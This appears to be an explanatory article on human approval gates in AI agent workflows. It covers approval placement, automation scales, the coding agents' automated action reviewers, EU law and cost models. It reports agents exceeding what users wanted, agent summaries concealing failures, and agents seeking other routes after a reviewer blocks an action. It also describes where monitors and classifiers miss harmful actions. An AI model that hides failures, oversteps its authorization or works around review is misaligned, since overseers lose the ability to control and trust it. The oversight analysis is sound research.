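# Human approval in AI agent workflows: where to place the final step and whether it prevents errors

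## The points at which a person can approve, execute or undo an agent's action

An AI agent is a software system in which an AI model uses tools to take actions such as running commands, filling in forms, moving money or sending messages. An end-to-end agent completes its task, including any steps with real consequences, without waiting for anyone. Other agents stop at one or more approval gates, where work halts until a person approves or rejects it. A prepare-only agent only produces a draft, which a person must then send or carry out. Which of these an agent does depends largely on how it is designed. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) argue in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* that developers can give a very capable agent little autonomy by making it consult its user before each action.

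Companies and regulators want a human step because agents make mistakes that cost money or can't be reversed. But *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) stresses that a person at that step won't necessarily catch the mistakes. The person may stop a wrong action or click "approve" out of habit, depending partly on where the step comes in the task, because its position determines what the person can see.

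### How an agent carries out a task

*Securing Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent's use of a computer as a control problem. The agent starts with a goal and some constraints. At each step until the task is complete, it receives a partial observation of its surroundings (a screenshot, the text of a web page, a tool's reply), updates its internal state and outputs an action. The paper writes the agent as a policy π(aₜ | hₜ, oₜ, g, c), where the action a at step t depends on the internal state h, the latest observation o, the goal g and the constraints c.

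Suppose a company has overcharged 40 customers and asks an agent to refund and email each of them. The agent first writes a plan to find the affected accounts, work out each difference, pay it back, email the customer and report. Then, for each customer, it opens an invoice, calculates the amount, calls the payment tool with an account number and that amount, and calls the email tool with an address and a text. It ends with a summary such as "40 customers refunded". By then it has made dozens of look-ups and at least 80 calls with effects outside the company (40 payments and 40 emails).

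The agent may pick the wrong accounts because its rule also catches customers whose price rose legitimately. It may enter 84.00 when the invoice supports 8.40. If the payment tool times out, the agent may repeat the call and pay someone twice; Chen and colleagues note that the state an agent needs is often hidden, delayed or stale. An email may combine one customer's name with another's refund.

### Six places for the human step

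In a plan preview, the person sees a handful of intended steps before the agent carries them out. They can still change nearly everything about the task, such as which customers to include, what counts as an overcharge, and whether the emails should wait until the payments clear. This is the easiest time to correct a misunderstanding. However, a plan cannot show a value that the agent will only produce later. In Chen and colleagues' terms, the person approves before most of the observations exist, so they cannot see the 84.00 or the timeout. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated a coding agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do. That assumption is risky because agents sometimes call the right tool with the wrong parameters.

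A permission prompt lets a person approve or refuse an action just before the agent takes it. The person sees one call with its arguments, such as a refund of 84.00 to account 1017. The amount is visible, but if the prompt doesn't include the invoice, the person has little to check it against. Prompts for single calls also don't reveal errors that involve several actions or a missing one. Two refunds to the same account, twelve prompts apart, each look fine, and a customer whom the agent skipped produces no prompt at all. The person has to make 80 decisions if the company gates payments and emails, and 120 if it also gates invoice look-ups. A common worry with this many prompts is approval fatigue, the decline in attention as requests repeat.

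One way to reduce the number of prompts is to ask only about irreversible actions. The blog essay *Confirmation Fatigue and the Protocol Gap in Agentic AI Oversight* (Ou, 2026) suggests letting the agent read freely, logging changes that someone can roll back, reviewing emails and support tickets in batches, and always requiring a person's approval for deletions, money transfers and changes to live systems. The refund task would then produce 40 payment prompts and a batch or two of emails. Each payment prompt would show the person the same information, and give the same chance to refuse, as if every action needed approval, but the person would not see the steps that led to it. If the agent copies the overcharges into a spreadsheet and shifts one column down a row, no prompt appears, because spreadsheet edits are reversible. Every later payment prompt then shows an amount that matches the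 spreadsheet but belongs to a different customer.

The sorting can also fail. Ou observes that deleting a file is reversible in a version-controlled repository but irreversible in storage that keeps no old versions. Chen and colleagues similarly note that a click, though about as minor an action as software offers, may confirm a destructive action. Feng and colleagues leave open the question of how to identify consequential actions reliably.

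A prepare-only agent leaves the person to press "send". For example, it fills in 40 refunds, writes 40 emails and stops. The person can edit any figure or sentence before anything leaves the company. Because the rows sit side by side, a duplicate or an 84.00 among single-digit amounts is easier to notice than in a series of separate prompts. Mitchell and colleagues recommend this kind of batch review for that reason. The drafts do not show how the agent arrived at them, such as which invoice a figure came from or which overcharged customer the search failed to return. They also cannot show that a payment will time out after the person presses "send". A "send all" button lets the person approve all 80 drafts at once instead of deciding on each.

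The person can also watch a live stream of the agent's actions and halt it or take over. The agent continues unless the person intervenes, and the person cannot recall anything that has already gone out. *To Intervene or not to Intervene* (Dekker and Woods, 1999), a study of air traffic controllers who supervise instead of directing each aircraft, explains that early intervention is hard to justify and late intervention is hard to carry out. Suppose the third of 40 refunds looks high. If the watcher stops the run at once, they may have halted correct work on a customer whom the company overcharged for a year. If they open the invoice first, the agent will be on customer 15 by the time they have an answer. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) states that such a watcher needs a signal that distinguishes a bad action from an unusual one. A wrong refund of an ordinary size gives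 no such signal because it looks like the other 39.

The last point is undo, after the agent has acted. The person can see the completed payments, the sent emails and the agent's summary. The payment records now contain every duplicate and every mistyped amount, so in that respect the person has a fuller view than at any earlier point. But they may no longer be able to reverse the action. The company can try to recover an excess refund, but it can correct a wrong email only by sending another. What the person learns also depends on which record they read. Mitchell and colleagues cite evidence that agents' reports can conceal failures, and they suggest checking summaries against the raw log of actions.

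Companies can combine these placements. A manager might approve the plan, release three refunds, and inspect the payment records before releasing the other 37. This is a small example of staged deployment, in which an action takes effect in steps with a check between them.

### Levels of automation, consent and exception, and user roles

Engineers were classifying such arrangements long before language models. The usual starting point is *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a review of how people control remote underwater vehicles, which gave rise to a ten-level scale of automation. In the version that Dekker and Woods reproduce, the machine offers no help at level 1 and suggests a single course of action at level 4. At level 5 it executes its suggestion if the human approves, which is how a permission prompt works. At level 6 the human has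 a limited time to veto before the machine acts. At level 7 the machine acts and then informs the human, so the human can only undo the action. At level 10 it decides everything and ignores the supervisor.

A known weakness of the scale is that one agent can be at different levels for different steps of its work. It can be at a high level for finding the overcharged customers and a low level for paying them. Largely for this reason, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens later divided automation into gathering information, analyzing it, choosing an action and executing it. Dekker and Woods also criticize the scale for leaving open how the human should decide when to step in.

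Aviation has a coarser distinction, between management by consent and management by exception, that may be more useful for agents. *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation* (Billings, 1991), written for NASA, defines management by consent as an arrangement in which the automation pursues the goals it has been given but needs the pilot's consent before each new phase of flight or certain critical procedures. Its example is the Airbus A320, which will not begin a programmed descent from cruising altitude until the pilot enables it. Under management by exception, the automation does everything unless the pilot objects. For agents, plan previews, permission prompts and the "send" button are forms of management by consent, while watching an agent and interrupting it is management by exception.

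Billings liked consent because it keeps pilots involved and aware of what the system is about to do. But he said the consent must be informed, and he thought researchers did not yet know how to keep it from "becoming perfunctory". He also warned that pilots resent tasks whose only purpose is to prove they are still in the cockpit, and find ways around them. A survey of 206 airline pilots, *Automation Management Strategies: Pilot Preferences and Operational Experiences*, found that they strongly preferred consent, mostly because it gave them control. Their preference shifted toward exception when time was short, workload was high or the task mattered little. All three conditions could apply to an office worker who has to clear 80 refund prompts before lunch.

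Feng and colleagues classify agents by what is left for the user to do. Their five roles look like this in the refund task:

| User's role | What the user does | Control the user keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Works through the refunds, asking the agent for an invoice summary or a draft | Full control; the agent acts only on request or with approval |
| Collaborator | Edits the plan, handles the disputed accounts, leaves the rest to the agent | Can edit the agent's work or take it over at any time |
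| Consultant | Answers questions, such as whether closed accounts qualify | Can pause the agent and request changes, but may be unable to edit or take over directly |
| Approver | Supplies a password, signs off payments | Yes or no at obstacles and at consequential actions |
| Observer | Reads the activity log | An emergency off-switch |

A collaborator edits the agent's plan and a consultant asks for revisions, but an approver sees the plan only for information, so displaying a plan does not always give the person a chance to approve or change it. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for grading the agents that organizations build for themselves, has adopted the five levels. The term "consultant" can cause confusion because an older scale by Morris and colleagues, described in the overview *Defining AI Agents* (2026), uses it for an AI that the human calls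 on.

A role describes what the design permits a person to do, which may be very different from what the person does. Feng and colleagues acknowledge this gap for the approver. They ask how designers can prevent "meaningless rubber stamping" and note that an agent able to earn revenue after one simple approval carries risks similar to those of an agent that needs no approval.

### When an approval counts as a check

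Finding out whether a gate works requires a falsifiable definition of meaningful engagement. To be meaningfully engaged, a person must have the information to tell whether the action is wrong, enough time to use it, and the authority to refuse. Their answer must also depend on whether the action is wrong.

The first part follows the requirements that *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) sets out for overseers, who need to know the system's state, outputs and risks, and need the opportunity and resources to stop or override it. An auditor can check most of this by looking at what the overseer's screen shows, how much time they have to act and what their job description says. Checking the second part requires data on the overseer's decisions. *Keeping an Eye on AI* treats monitoring as a signal detection task, in which a person searches for cues that point to a problem. *On the Quest for Effectiveness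 in Human Oversight* (2024) describes the two kinds of error possible in such a task. People who rely too heavily on a system miss its wrong outputs, and people who trust it too little, or themselves too much, override correct ones.

Evaluating a reviewer requires two measures, because a reviewer who stops every action also stops every wrong one. The detection rate is the share of wrong actions that the reviewer stops, and the false-stop rate is the share of acceptable actions that the reviewer stops. If the two rates are equal, the reviewer's decision gives no information about whether an action was wrong, however conscientious the reviewer looks.

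The approval rate, which is much easier to collect, mixes the two with a third quantity. If p is the share of actions that are wrong, D the detection rate and F the false-stop rate, then

approval rate = 1 − [p × D + (1 − p) × F].

The invented counts below show the effect for three reviewers who each handle 1,000 refund requests.

| Reviewer | Wrong refunds stopped | Acceptable refunds stopped | Approval rate | Detection rate | False-stop rate |
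|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 36 of 40 | 14 of 960 | 95% | 90% | 1.5% |
| B | 2 of 40 | 48 of 960 | 95% | 5% | 5% |
| C | 9 of 10 | 1 of 990 | 99% | 90% | 0.1% |

Reviewers A and B have the same approval rate, but A lets four wrong refunds through and B lets 38 through. Stopping every twentieth request without reading it would, on average, let through as many as B does. When 40 of 1,000 requests are wrong refunds, a reviewer with a 95% approval rate could be catching all of them, none of them or any number in between. Reviewer C approves the most and looks the most like a rubber stamp, but C's agent makes fewer mistakes, and C catches them as reliably as A does. Trends are ambiguous for the same reason. Mitchell and colleagues suggest tracking whether reviewers disagree with an agent less over time, as a possible sign of growing acquiescence, but disagreement would also fall if the agent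 were improving.

The better measures are harder to obtain because someone has to know which actions were wrong. Experimenters know this because they design the cases, and a company can plant known errors among real requests. The estimates are also less reliable when errors are rare. C's 90% is based on ten cases, and one more miss would have made it 80%.

Each detection rate depends on the approval gate and the mix of errors. Suppose that 30 of the 40 wrong refunds that A and B faced occurred because the agent mistyped the amount while running, and the other ten came from a faulty rule in the plan for choosing customers. A reviewer who saw only the plan could have stopped at most those ten, or 25%, no matter how carefully they read.

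## How current products and rules place the human step

Product documentation shows where a company intends the human step to be, and legal texts show what a legislator expects of the person who takes it. Neither is evidence of what people do at that step, but both determine what a person can see and refuse. For coding agents, this changed considerably during 2026. Anthropic and Cursor, which both sell coding agents, stopped treating human approval of every action as the norm. They now steer users toward automated action review, in which a second model or a set of rules allows or blocks the agent's actions instead of a person.

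### Claude Code's permission modes

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, reads and edits files on the user's computer, runs shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) and connects to the internet. Anthropic documents six permission modes for it. In Manual mode, the agent shows a permission prompt before most edits, commands and network requests. "Accept edits" mode lets it change, move and delete files in the project folder, and the user reviews the changes afterwards. In plan mode, it can explore the project but cannot edit it until the user approves a plan. In auto mode, a separate model called a classifier replaces most user approvals, allowing or blocking each action it reviews. "Don't ask" mode refuses anything that would have caused a prompt, which suits unattended jobs. Bypass mode removes almost all prompts and checks.

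Approving a plan in Claude Code also determines how later actions are approved. The user can approve the plan and continue in auto mode, approve it and review each edit, or send it back with comments. They can also rewrite the plan in a text editor, which makes them a collaborator in Feng and colleagues' scheme. Awkwardly, Shift+Tab normally switches between modes but approves the plan while the approval question is on the screen.

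Until August 2026, new Claude Code sessions started in Manual mode by default. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode from August 14, and Hall's *PSA* (2026), on the news site 9to5Mac, reported the switch that day. According to Anthropic's changelog, the default reached interactive sessions on every plan and provider on September 28. On October 22, Anthropic said that most Claude apps would make the same change the following week for new sessions on Pro, Max and Team. Its stated reasons include that users approve nearly every permission prompt and that auto mode stopped far more dangerous commands than paid testers did.

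Some sessions still start in Manual mode, including those of organizations that use Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the American health-privacy law, and those run by unattended scripts. Nobody is there to answer a script's approval prompts, so Claude Code denies any action that needs approval unless the script's owner has arranged for approval beforehand.

### How auto mode reviews an action

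Suppose a developer asks Claude Code to tidy up a software project. The agent wants to read some files, edit a few, run the tests and delete old branches (parallel versions of the code) from a shared server. Claude Code takes each of these actions through a fixed order of steps and stops at the first that settles the matter:

1. The user's and the organization's own rules come first. A deny rule blocks the action, an ask rule brings up a prompt and an allow rule lets the action run. Claude Code sets aside allow rules so broad that they would permit almost any code, such as a rule for every Python command, because the riskiest commands would then never reach the classifier.
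2. Reading files and editing those in the project folder need no review, apart from some protected files and the first read outside the folder.
3. Almost everything else goes to the classifier, including most shell commands and web requests.
4. If the classifier blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and continues with the task.

In this example the edits go through at the second step, and the deletion reaches the classifier.

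Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) says the classifier has two stages. In the first, the model is told to err on the side of blocking and gives a one-word verdict. The second stage runs only if that verdict is "block", and in it the model reasons about the same action before answering. On 10,000 real actions from Anthropic's staff, the first stage alone would have stopped 8.5% of the harmless ones, and the two stages together stopped 0.4%. The second stage also lets more bad actions through. On 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what its user wanted, the share the classifier missed rose from 6.6% after the first stage to 17% after both.

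That is a detection rate of 83% with a very low false-stop rate, but 52 cases is a small sample, and Anthropic has since changed the model behind the classifier. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. Anthropic considers this a substantial improvement for people who had been skipping all checks, but "arguably a regression" for those who had been reading every prompt carefully.

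The classifier receives the user's messages, most of the agent's tool calls and the project's standing instructions. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, because a persuasive one might win approval for a bad action. In the standard setup it doesn't receive the results of tool calls either, because a web page or file could contain text written to manipulate its decision. Without those results, it often can't determine where a value came from. For example, if the agent cancels job "abc123" and the user never mentioned that job, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked up the name or made it up. A similar classifier reviewing a refund agent would receive the call to pay 84.00 but not the invoice for 8.40, so it would have no more information than a person looking at a bare permission prompt.

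The classifier mainly checks whether the user authorized the action. Helping with the user's goal is not enough, so "clean up my branches" does not authorize a mass deletion on the server. The default list of blocked actions includes releasing software to live systems, deleting cloud storage in bulk, destroying files that existed before the session, granting access rights, sending sensitive data outside, and force-pushing, which overwrites a project's shared history. Many of these actions are irreversible, as in Ou's proposal for sorting actions, but others are on the list because they affect people who never agreed to them.

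A user can lift some blocks by giving permission in the conversation, but the permission must name what makes the action dangerous. Permission to force-push, for example, must name the branch. Each permission normally covers one action. Sending secrets or code to an outside destination is in a stricter category that the classifier is designed never to approve, so the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. The classifier also enforces prohibitions. If the user writes "wait until I review before deploying", it blocks deployments until the user lifts the restriction. But it rereads that sentence from the conversation each time, so the restriction can disappear when Claude Code condenses a long conversation. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for anyone who needs a guarantee.

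After a block, the agent usually looks for a safer way to do the job or asks the user. The user sees a notification and can approve the action from a list of recent blocks. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and permission prompts return. Auto mode resumes once the user approves the prompted action. In an unattended run, nobody is there to answer a prompt. In March, Claude Code ended such a run when it reached either limit, but according to the current documentation, the action doesn't run and the agent continues. Both limits count only blocked actions, so harmful actions that the classifier allows don't bring back the prompts.

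Auto mode also encourages the agent to keep working without asking clarifying questions, so users have fewer chances to notice a misunderstanding. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure (the live systems that customers depend on) themselves. Because sessions no longer start in Manual mode, anyone following that advice has to switch modes or write an ask rule for the relevant commands in advance.

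### Automated review in Cursor and Codex

Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, both rely more on a sandbox than Claude Code's auto mode does. A sandbox limits which files and network addresses a command can reach. According to Cursor's *Run Modes*, actions on the user's approved list run immediately, other shell commands run in the sandbox where possible, and a classifier reviews the rest. In OpenAI's *Auto-review*, a second Codex agent reviews only requests to go beyond what the sandbox or the approval settings permit.

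| | Claude Code, auto mode | Cursor, Auto-review | Codex, Auto-review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs without the reviewer | File reads, edits in the project folder, most actions under allow rules | Permitted calls and sandboxed commands | Routine actions that the sandbox and settings allow |
| What the reviewer can use | User's messages and tool calls, usually without results | The call and the user's request; it can also open files | A shortened conversation with tool results; it can also make read-only checks |
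| After a block | Agent looks for a safer route or asks | Agent tries another approach, or Cursor shows a prompt | Agent must find a materially safer route or ask |
| Limit on repeated blocks | Prompts return after 3 in a row or 20 in a session | None documented | Turn ends after 3 in a row or 10 in the last 50 reviews |
| Status | Default since August 2026 | Recommended default since May 2026 | Optional |

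The second row reflects a disagreement about design. Gomes and McPeak, in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, point out that nobody can judge a command such as "python script.py" without knowing what is in the script, so Cursor's classifier can open the file. Anthropic's classifier can assess a script that the agent wrote earlier in the session, since the text is in the tool calls. For a script that already existed, it has only the command and the conversation. Opening files gives Cursor's classifier more of the relevant facts but also exposes it to more text that someone may have planted.

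When Cursor's classifier blocks an action, Cursor prompts the user if the agent still judges the action to be justified. When Codex's reviewer denies an action, Codex tells the agent not to pursue the same outcome by a workaround. The user can overrule the denial for one retry of that exact action, but the reviewer also checks the retry and may deny it again.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 agent actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox, and the other 720 would each have interrupted someone under manual approval. Instead, an automatic reviewer approved 713 and denied seven. Codex found another way after four of the denials and stopped to ask after the other three, so a person had three decisions to make instead of 720.

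The snapshot implies a block rate of about 1%, and Gomes and McPeak report about 4% for Cursor's classifier. This difference doesn't show that Cursor's reviewer is stricter or better, because the two receive different requests and a block rate is as ambiguous as an approval rate. Trębacz and colleagues report a detection rate of 90.3% on artificial cases in which the agent oversteps, but this may not be comparable with Anthropic's 83%, which comes from real incidents that could be harder or easier to detect. OpenAI also warns that the reviewer never examines what happens inside the sandbox. If an agent ruins files it has permission to edit, the reviewer won't catch the error, so whoever reads the work afterwards has to.

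The companies differ in how firmly they push users toward these modes. Cursor withdrew its "Ask Every Time" option for new users a week before it made Auto-review the recommended default, though leaving the list of permitted actions empty has the same effect. In its forum announcement, *Auto-review Run Mode*, Cursor called the feature a "best-effort convenience, not a security boundary". In the forum thread *Run mode not respected*, a user objected that a pre-ticked checkbox on approval prompts changed the mode for all later work. A staff member conceded that this wasn't clear enough about consent. Claude Code makes the same shortcut more visible by offering the answer "Yes, and switch to auto mode" on some prompts.

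OpenAI has been slower to change the default. *权限*, the Chinese edition of its permissions guide, recommends "Ask for approval" for most tasks as of September 2026, and desktop app users have to enable Auto-review in the settings. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* explains that the company turns on Auto-review for its own staff but requires approval for unfamiliar internet domains.

Products also differ in what they do when the automated reviewer fails. The coding agent from the data company Snowflake shows an ordinary approval prompt if the classifier crashes or takes too long, according to Snowflake's *Permission modes*. Anthropic's Claude Code generally denies an action if it gets no verdict. Both choices are cautious, but Snowflake's interrupts the user, while Anthropic's holds up the agent. The open-source agent OpenClaw has a reviewer that passes anything it cannot safely approve to a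 person, according to OpenClaw's *Permission modes*.

### Agents that browse, buy and send

Mistakes outside coding are often harder to reverse, since a sent email has no version history. The *Operator System Card* (OpenAI, 2025) sets out three tiers of control for Operator, a browsing agent. OpenAI kept them in ChatGPT agent, which replaced Operator later that year. In the first tier, confirmation, the agent asks before it completes an action with outside effects, such as placing an order or sending a message. In the second, watch mode, the agent works on sensitive sites such as email only while the user is present, and it pauses if they become inactive or leave the page. In the third, refusal, the agent should decline tasks such as bank transfers even if the user asks.

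Confirmation requires the user to make a decision about a visible action, while watch mode requires continuous attention. However, software can only check for signs of presence, such as an open tab or a moving mouse. Billings warned about a similar task in cockpits, where a pilot has to prove that they are still there. Refusal requires no attention, but the user loses the agent's help with that step. For apps that users connect to ChatGPT, OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes a card that may appear before an action, with the app, the proposed action and buttons to allow or decline it.

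Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* describes a similar division for an agent that works in a web browser. Automated review is the default in the newer version of its side panel. In every mode, the agent needs explicit permission to enter sensitive information or grant authorizations, and it may not make purchases, carry out financial transactions or permanently delete anything. It could therefore only prepare the 40 refunds, and a person would have to make the payments. The older side panel shows a plan that lists the websites the agent will visit. In the newer one, a user who chooses manual approval sees no plan and gets a request before each action, which moves approval from the whole task to individual actions.

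Microsoft's *Magentic-UI, an experimental human-centered web agent* describes a research system with both gates. The user can edit the plan before anything happens, and the agent asks for approval before actions that may be irreversible. The user also sets how often it asks. The agent could misjudge which actions need approval, which is the misclassification problem that Ou and Chen and colleagues raised.

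Amazon's Bedrock Agents, a service companies use to build their own agents, lets developers choose whether the agent or the company's application carries out an action. With user confirmation, the application shows the user the function call the agent proposes, and the agent makes the call if the user approves. With return of control, the agent chooses the function and its input values and sends them to the application. The application carries out the action and returns the result, and the agent continues.

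In the refund task, user confirmation would let a clerk accept or reject a payment of 84.00. With return of control, the company's software could first compare the amount with the invoice and let the clerk correct it to 8.40 before paying. The software could also pay the 84.00 immediately without showing it to anyone, so return of control includes a human check only if the company builds one.

### Drafts, dry runs, pull requests and test copies

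The simplest form of staged deployment is a draft, such as an email that has no effect until it is sent. A dry run calculates what an action would change without changing it. Terraform, a widely used tool for managing cloud servers, has a "plan" command that lists what it would create, alter or destroy, and a separate "apply" command that makes the changes. Someone who reads the list can see, for example, that a small configuration edit would delete a database. If the servers change between the two commands, a saved plan is out of date and Terraform will not apply it. Most approval prompts lack this protection against outdated approvals.

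A pull request is a proposed change to shared code. The agent edits its own branch, automated tests run on it, and a colleague compares the finished change with the old version before merging it into the main branch, where it can affect other people's work. Anthropic says Adobe and the self-driving firm Nuro let agents run in auto mode and deliver finished pull requests, Adobe for its website's pricing pages and Nuro for overnight research. Cursor's cloud agents, which run on separate machines, never ask for approval of an action, so a review like this one is the main check on them.

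A test copy gives the agent a duplicate system to act on. If the refund agent ran against a copy of the billing system and a simulated payment service, two refunds to the same account would show up in the totals, but a payment that times out only under real traffic would not. A limited release can catch some of the problems a test copy misses because it exposes a few real customers to the change first. Software teams often do this with a feature flag, a switch that turns a new function on for a small share of users.

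Stages help only if the agent can't pass the check by itself. By default, Claude Code's classifier blocks the agent from merging a pull request that no person has approved, approving its own pull request, or switching off the automated tests. It also blocks comments that would trigger a deployment and changes to feature flags in live systems. In March, auto mode also blocked pushes straight to a project's main branch, but according to Anthropic's current documentation, it now allows them by default. A team that relies on pull requests as its human step now has to enforce them through its code host's branch protection or an ask rule.

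### What the law asks of an overseer

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. High-risk systems include those used for hiring, credit scoring and access to public benefits. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. They should also stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's proposal without enough independent checking. Article 26 requires the organization using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

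Article 14 mostly does not specify where the human step must go. Depending on the risk, prior approval, live supervision with a stop button or later reversal could all satisfy it. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognizing faces at a distance, where two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exemptions for police and border work. The article requires conditions under which a person could catch errors, which correspond to the information, time and authority in the definition of a meaningful check, but it does not set a detection rate. It leaves the organizations involved to determine whether the person's answers change when there are errors.

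The Act's original timetable applied these duties to the listed high-risk uses from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2, 2027 at the latest for those uses and August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products. A company's deadline therefore depends on that amendment and on the type of system. An ordinary refund agent would probably fall outside the high-risk category.

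Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that a contract requires, that a law authorizes or that the person has explicitly agreed to. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the decision.

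Under 2018 guidelines from European data protection authorities, a company can't avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by having an employee approve whatever the agent proposes. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and a token gesture doesn't count. In the SCHUFA case of December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that an automatically produced credit score can itself be the decision if a lender draws strongly on it. Human approval after the score may then come too late to avoid the article.

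Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026 as voluntary guidance. It recommends that organizations define checkpoints at which an agent needs a person's approval, particularly before high-stakes actions, before irreversible ones such as payments or permanent deletion, and when the agent behaves unusually. It also recommends keeping approval requests easy to understand and auditing whether the oversight still works. Claude Code's auto mode blocks many of the same actions, but while Singapore's checkpoints require a person to decide, an agent blocked in auto mode may find another route, and the person may never have to make a decision.

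### Whether a named approver should carry the blame

Companies and legislators also want a human step so that someone is responsible when things go wrong. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that the nearest human operator in a highly automated system may absorb the blame for a failure and so protect the technology and the organization behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Her cases include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 and the crash of Air France flight 447 in 2009. Public accounts of both focused on the operators' errors and gave less weight to the confusing systems they were using.

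When a clerk approves 80 refund prompts before lunch, the log records the clerk's name next to every payment, but not that a prompt left out the invoice or that the manager expected the queue to be empty by noon. If the company later finds a mistaken refund of 84.00, the log makes the error look like the clerk's choice.

A serious argument for naming an approver is that otherwise nobody may feel obliged to check the work. The person who signs knows they will have to explain the result, and a harmed customer knows whom to ask. The US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 relies on this accountability by requiring a public company's chief executive and finance chief to personally certify its financial reports, partly because executives had been able to plead ignorance of false accounts.

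Those executives, however, certify the figures and also state that they are responsible for the company's internal controls and have evaluated them. They can also change those controls. The clerk can refuse a payment but cannot add the invoice to the screen, slow the queue or replace the agent. The Sarbanes-Oxley model therefore supports naming the manager who chose the agent, its gates and the number of prompts per hour as the signatory for the refund agent. It is fair to hold the clerk responsible for a refund if the screen showed it was wrong and the clerk had time to check it.

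## Models of when a check is worth its cost

An approval gate is useful when it stops a harmful action, but each use takes a person's time and effort. Several models compare this benefit with the burden. They can show how attentive people would have to be for a gate to be worthwhile, and where in a task their attention is most useful, but they cannot establish how attentive people actually are.

### The net benefit of one gate

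Suppose a person reviews each action before the agent takes it. Compared with letting the agent proceed, the expected net benefit per action is

p × d × L − c − (1 − p) × f × D.

Here p is the chance that the action is harmful, d is the detection rate, L is the loss the company avoids by stopping a harmful action, and c is the cost of one review. The last term covers acceptable actions, where f is the false-stop rate and D is the cost of a wrong stop, such as a delayed refund.

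Suppose one action in 1,000 is harmful (p), each harmful action causes a $5,000 loss (L), each review costs 50 cents of someone's time (c), and the reviewer never stops an acceptable action (f = 0). The break-even detection rate is then c/(pL), or 10%. A reviewer who catches 13.6% of harmful actions saves 0.001 × 0.136 × $5,000, or 68 cents per action, for a net gain of 18 cents. One who catches 5% saves 25 cents, for a net loss of 25 cents. The dollar figures are invented, but both detection rates come from Anthropic's test with paid testers, the lower one from late in long sessions.

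Small changes to the other terms can reverse the result. If the better reviewer also stops 1% of acceptable actions, and each one stopped costs $20, the gain of 18 cents becomes a loss of 2 cents. If the agent improves until only one action in 10,000 is harmful, a perfect reviewer just breaks even. An automated reviewer placed before the person also leaves fewer harmful actions to catch. If it removes 83% of them, the person has to catch about 59% of the rest for the gate to be worth its cost.

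Frequent small errors can justify an approval step, just as rare large ones can. If 4% of refunds are wrong and each wrong refund overpays by $75.60 ($84.00 instead of $8.40), the expected loss is about $3 per refund issued. A 50-cent review of each refund then pays for itself if it catches at least about 17% of the errors.

*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) gives a similar rule for checking figures that software has read from documents. If q is the chance that a figure is correct before review, r is the chance that it is wrong after review, c is the cost of review and L is the loss from a wrong figure, review is worth its cost only when q < 1 − r − c/L. Reviewers can also introduce errors. If the software misreads one figure in 1,000 and a clerk mistypes one in 1,000 while checking, the review is worthless even if it costs nothing.

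All these sums are averages, so they don't show whether a company could survive a particular loss. A company that could not may sensibly pay for a gate that loses 25 cents per action, much as people buy insurance that costs more than it returns on average.

### How undo and extra prompts change the sum

Reversibility lowers L. If the company can always reverse the $5,000 mistake for $200, even a perfect reviewer saves only 20 cents per action, so a 50-cent review costs more than it saves. But someone has to notice the mistake in time. If that happens 90% of the time, the average loss per harmful action is $680, and the review is worth its cost if the reviewer catches more than 74% of harmful actions.

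Many actions that look reversible are only partly reversible. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for exact restoration. There must be a full record of the earlier state, the person or agent responsible must be able to restore it without anyone else's help, and no outsider can have seen or acted on the change. In their tests, restoring an old copy of a file erased edits someone had made after the agent's. A sent email fails the third condition, so its L stays high.

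Estimates of reversibility are uncertain. Waghmare and Sufi drafted reversibility ratings for 536 agent tools, and Sufi reviewed a sample, mostly by approving an AI's suggestions in batches. In 75 of his 148 ratings he agreed with the draft, and in 67 he rated the tool as harder to reverse.

Extra prompts can lower d. Suppose an agent takes 20 actions a day with the risk and cost in the illustration, and the reviewer catches 17% of the harmful ones, roughly what Anthropic measured early in a session. The prompts then save $7 a day more than they cost. If the company adds 60 prompts for harmless file reads and detection falls to 5%, the original 20 prompts cost $5 a day more than they save, and the new ones waste another $30 a day of the reviewer's time.

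In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated a reviewer's declining reliability using 125 actions by a coding agent. The simulated reviewer judged the first 25 requests perfectly, then became two percentage points less reliable with each further request until reliability reached 20%. When the reviewer saw every action, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. When an automatic risk score selected 64% of the actions for review, 42% of the dangerous ones got through. With a larger reviewer capacity, the best share of actions to review rose but stayed below 100%.

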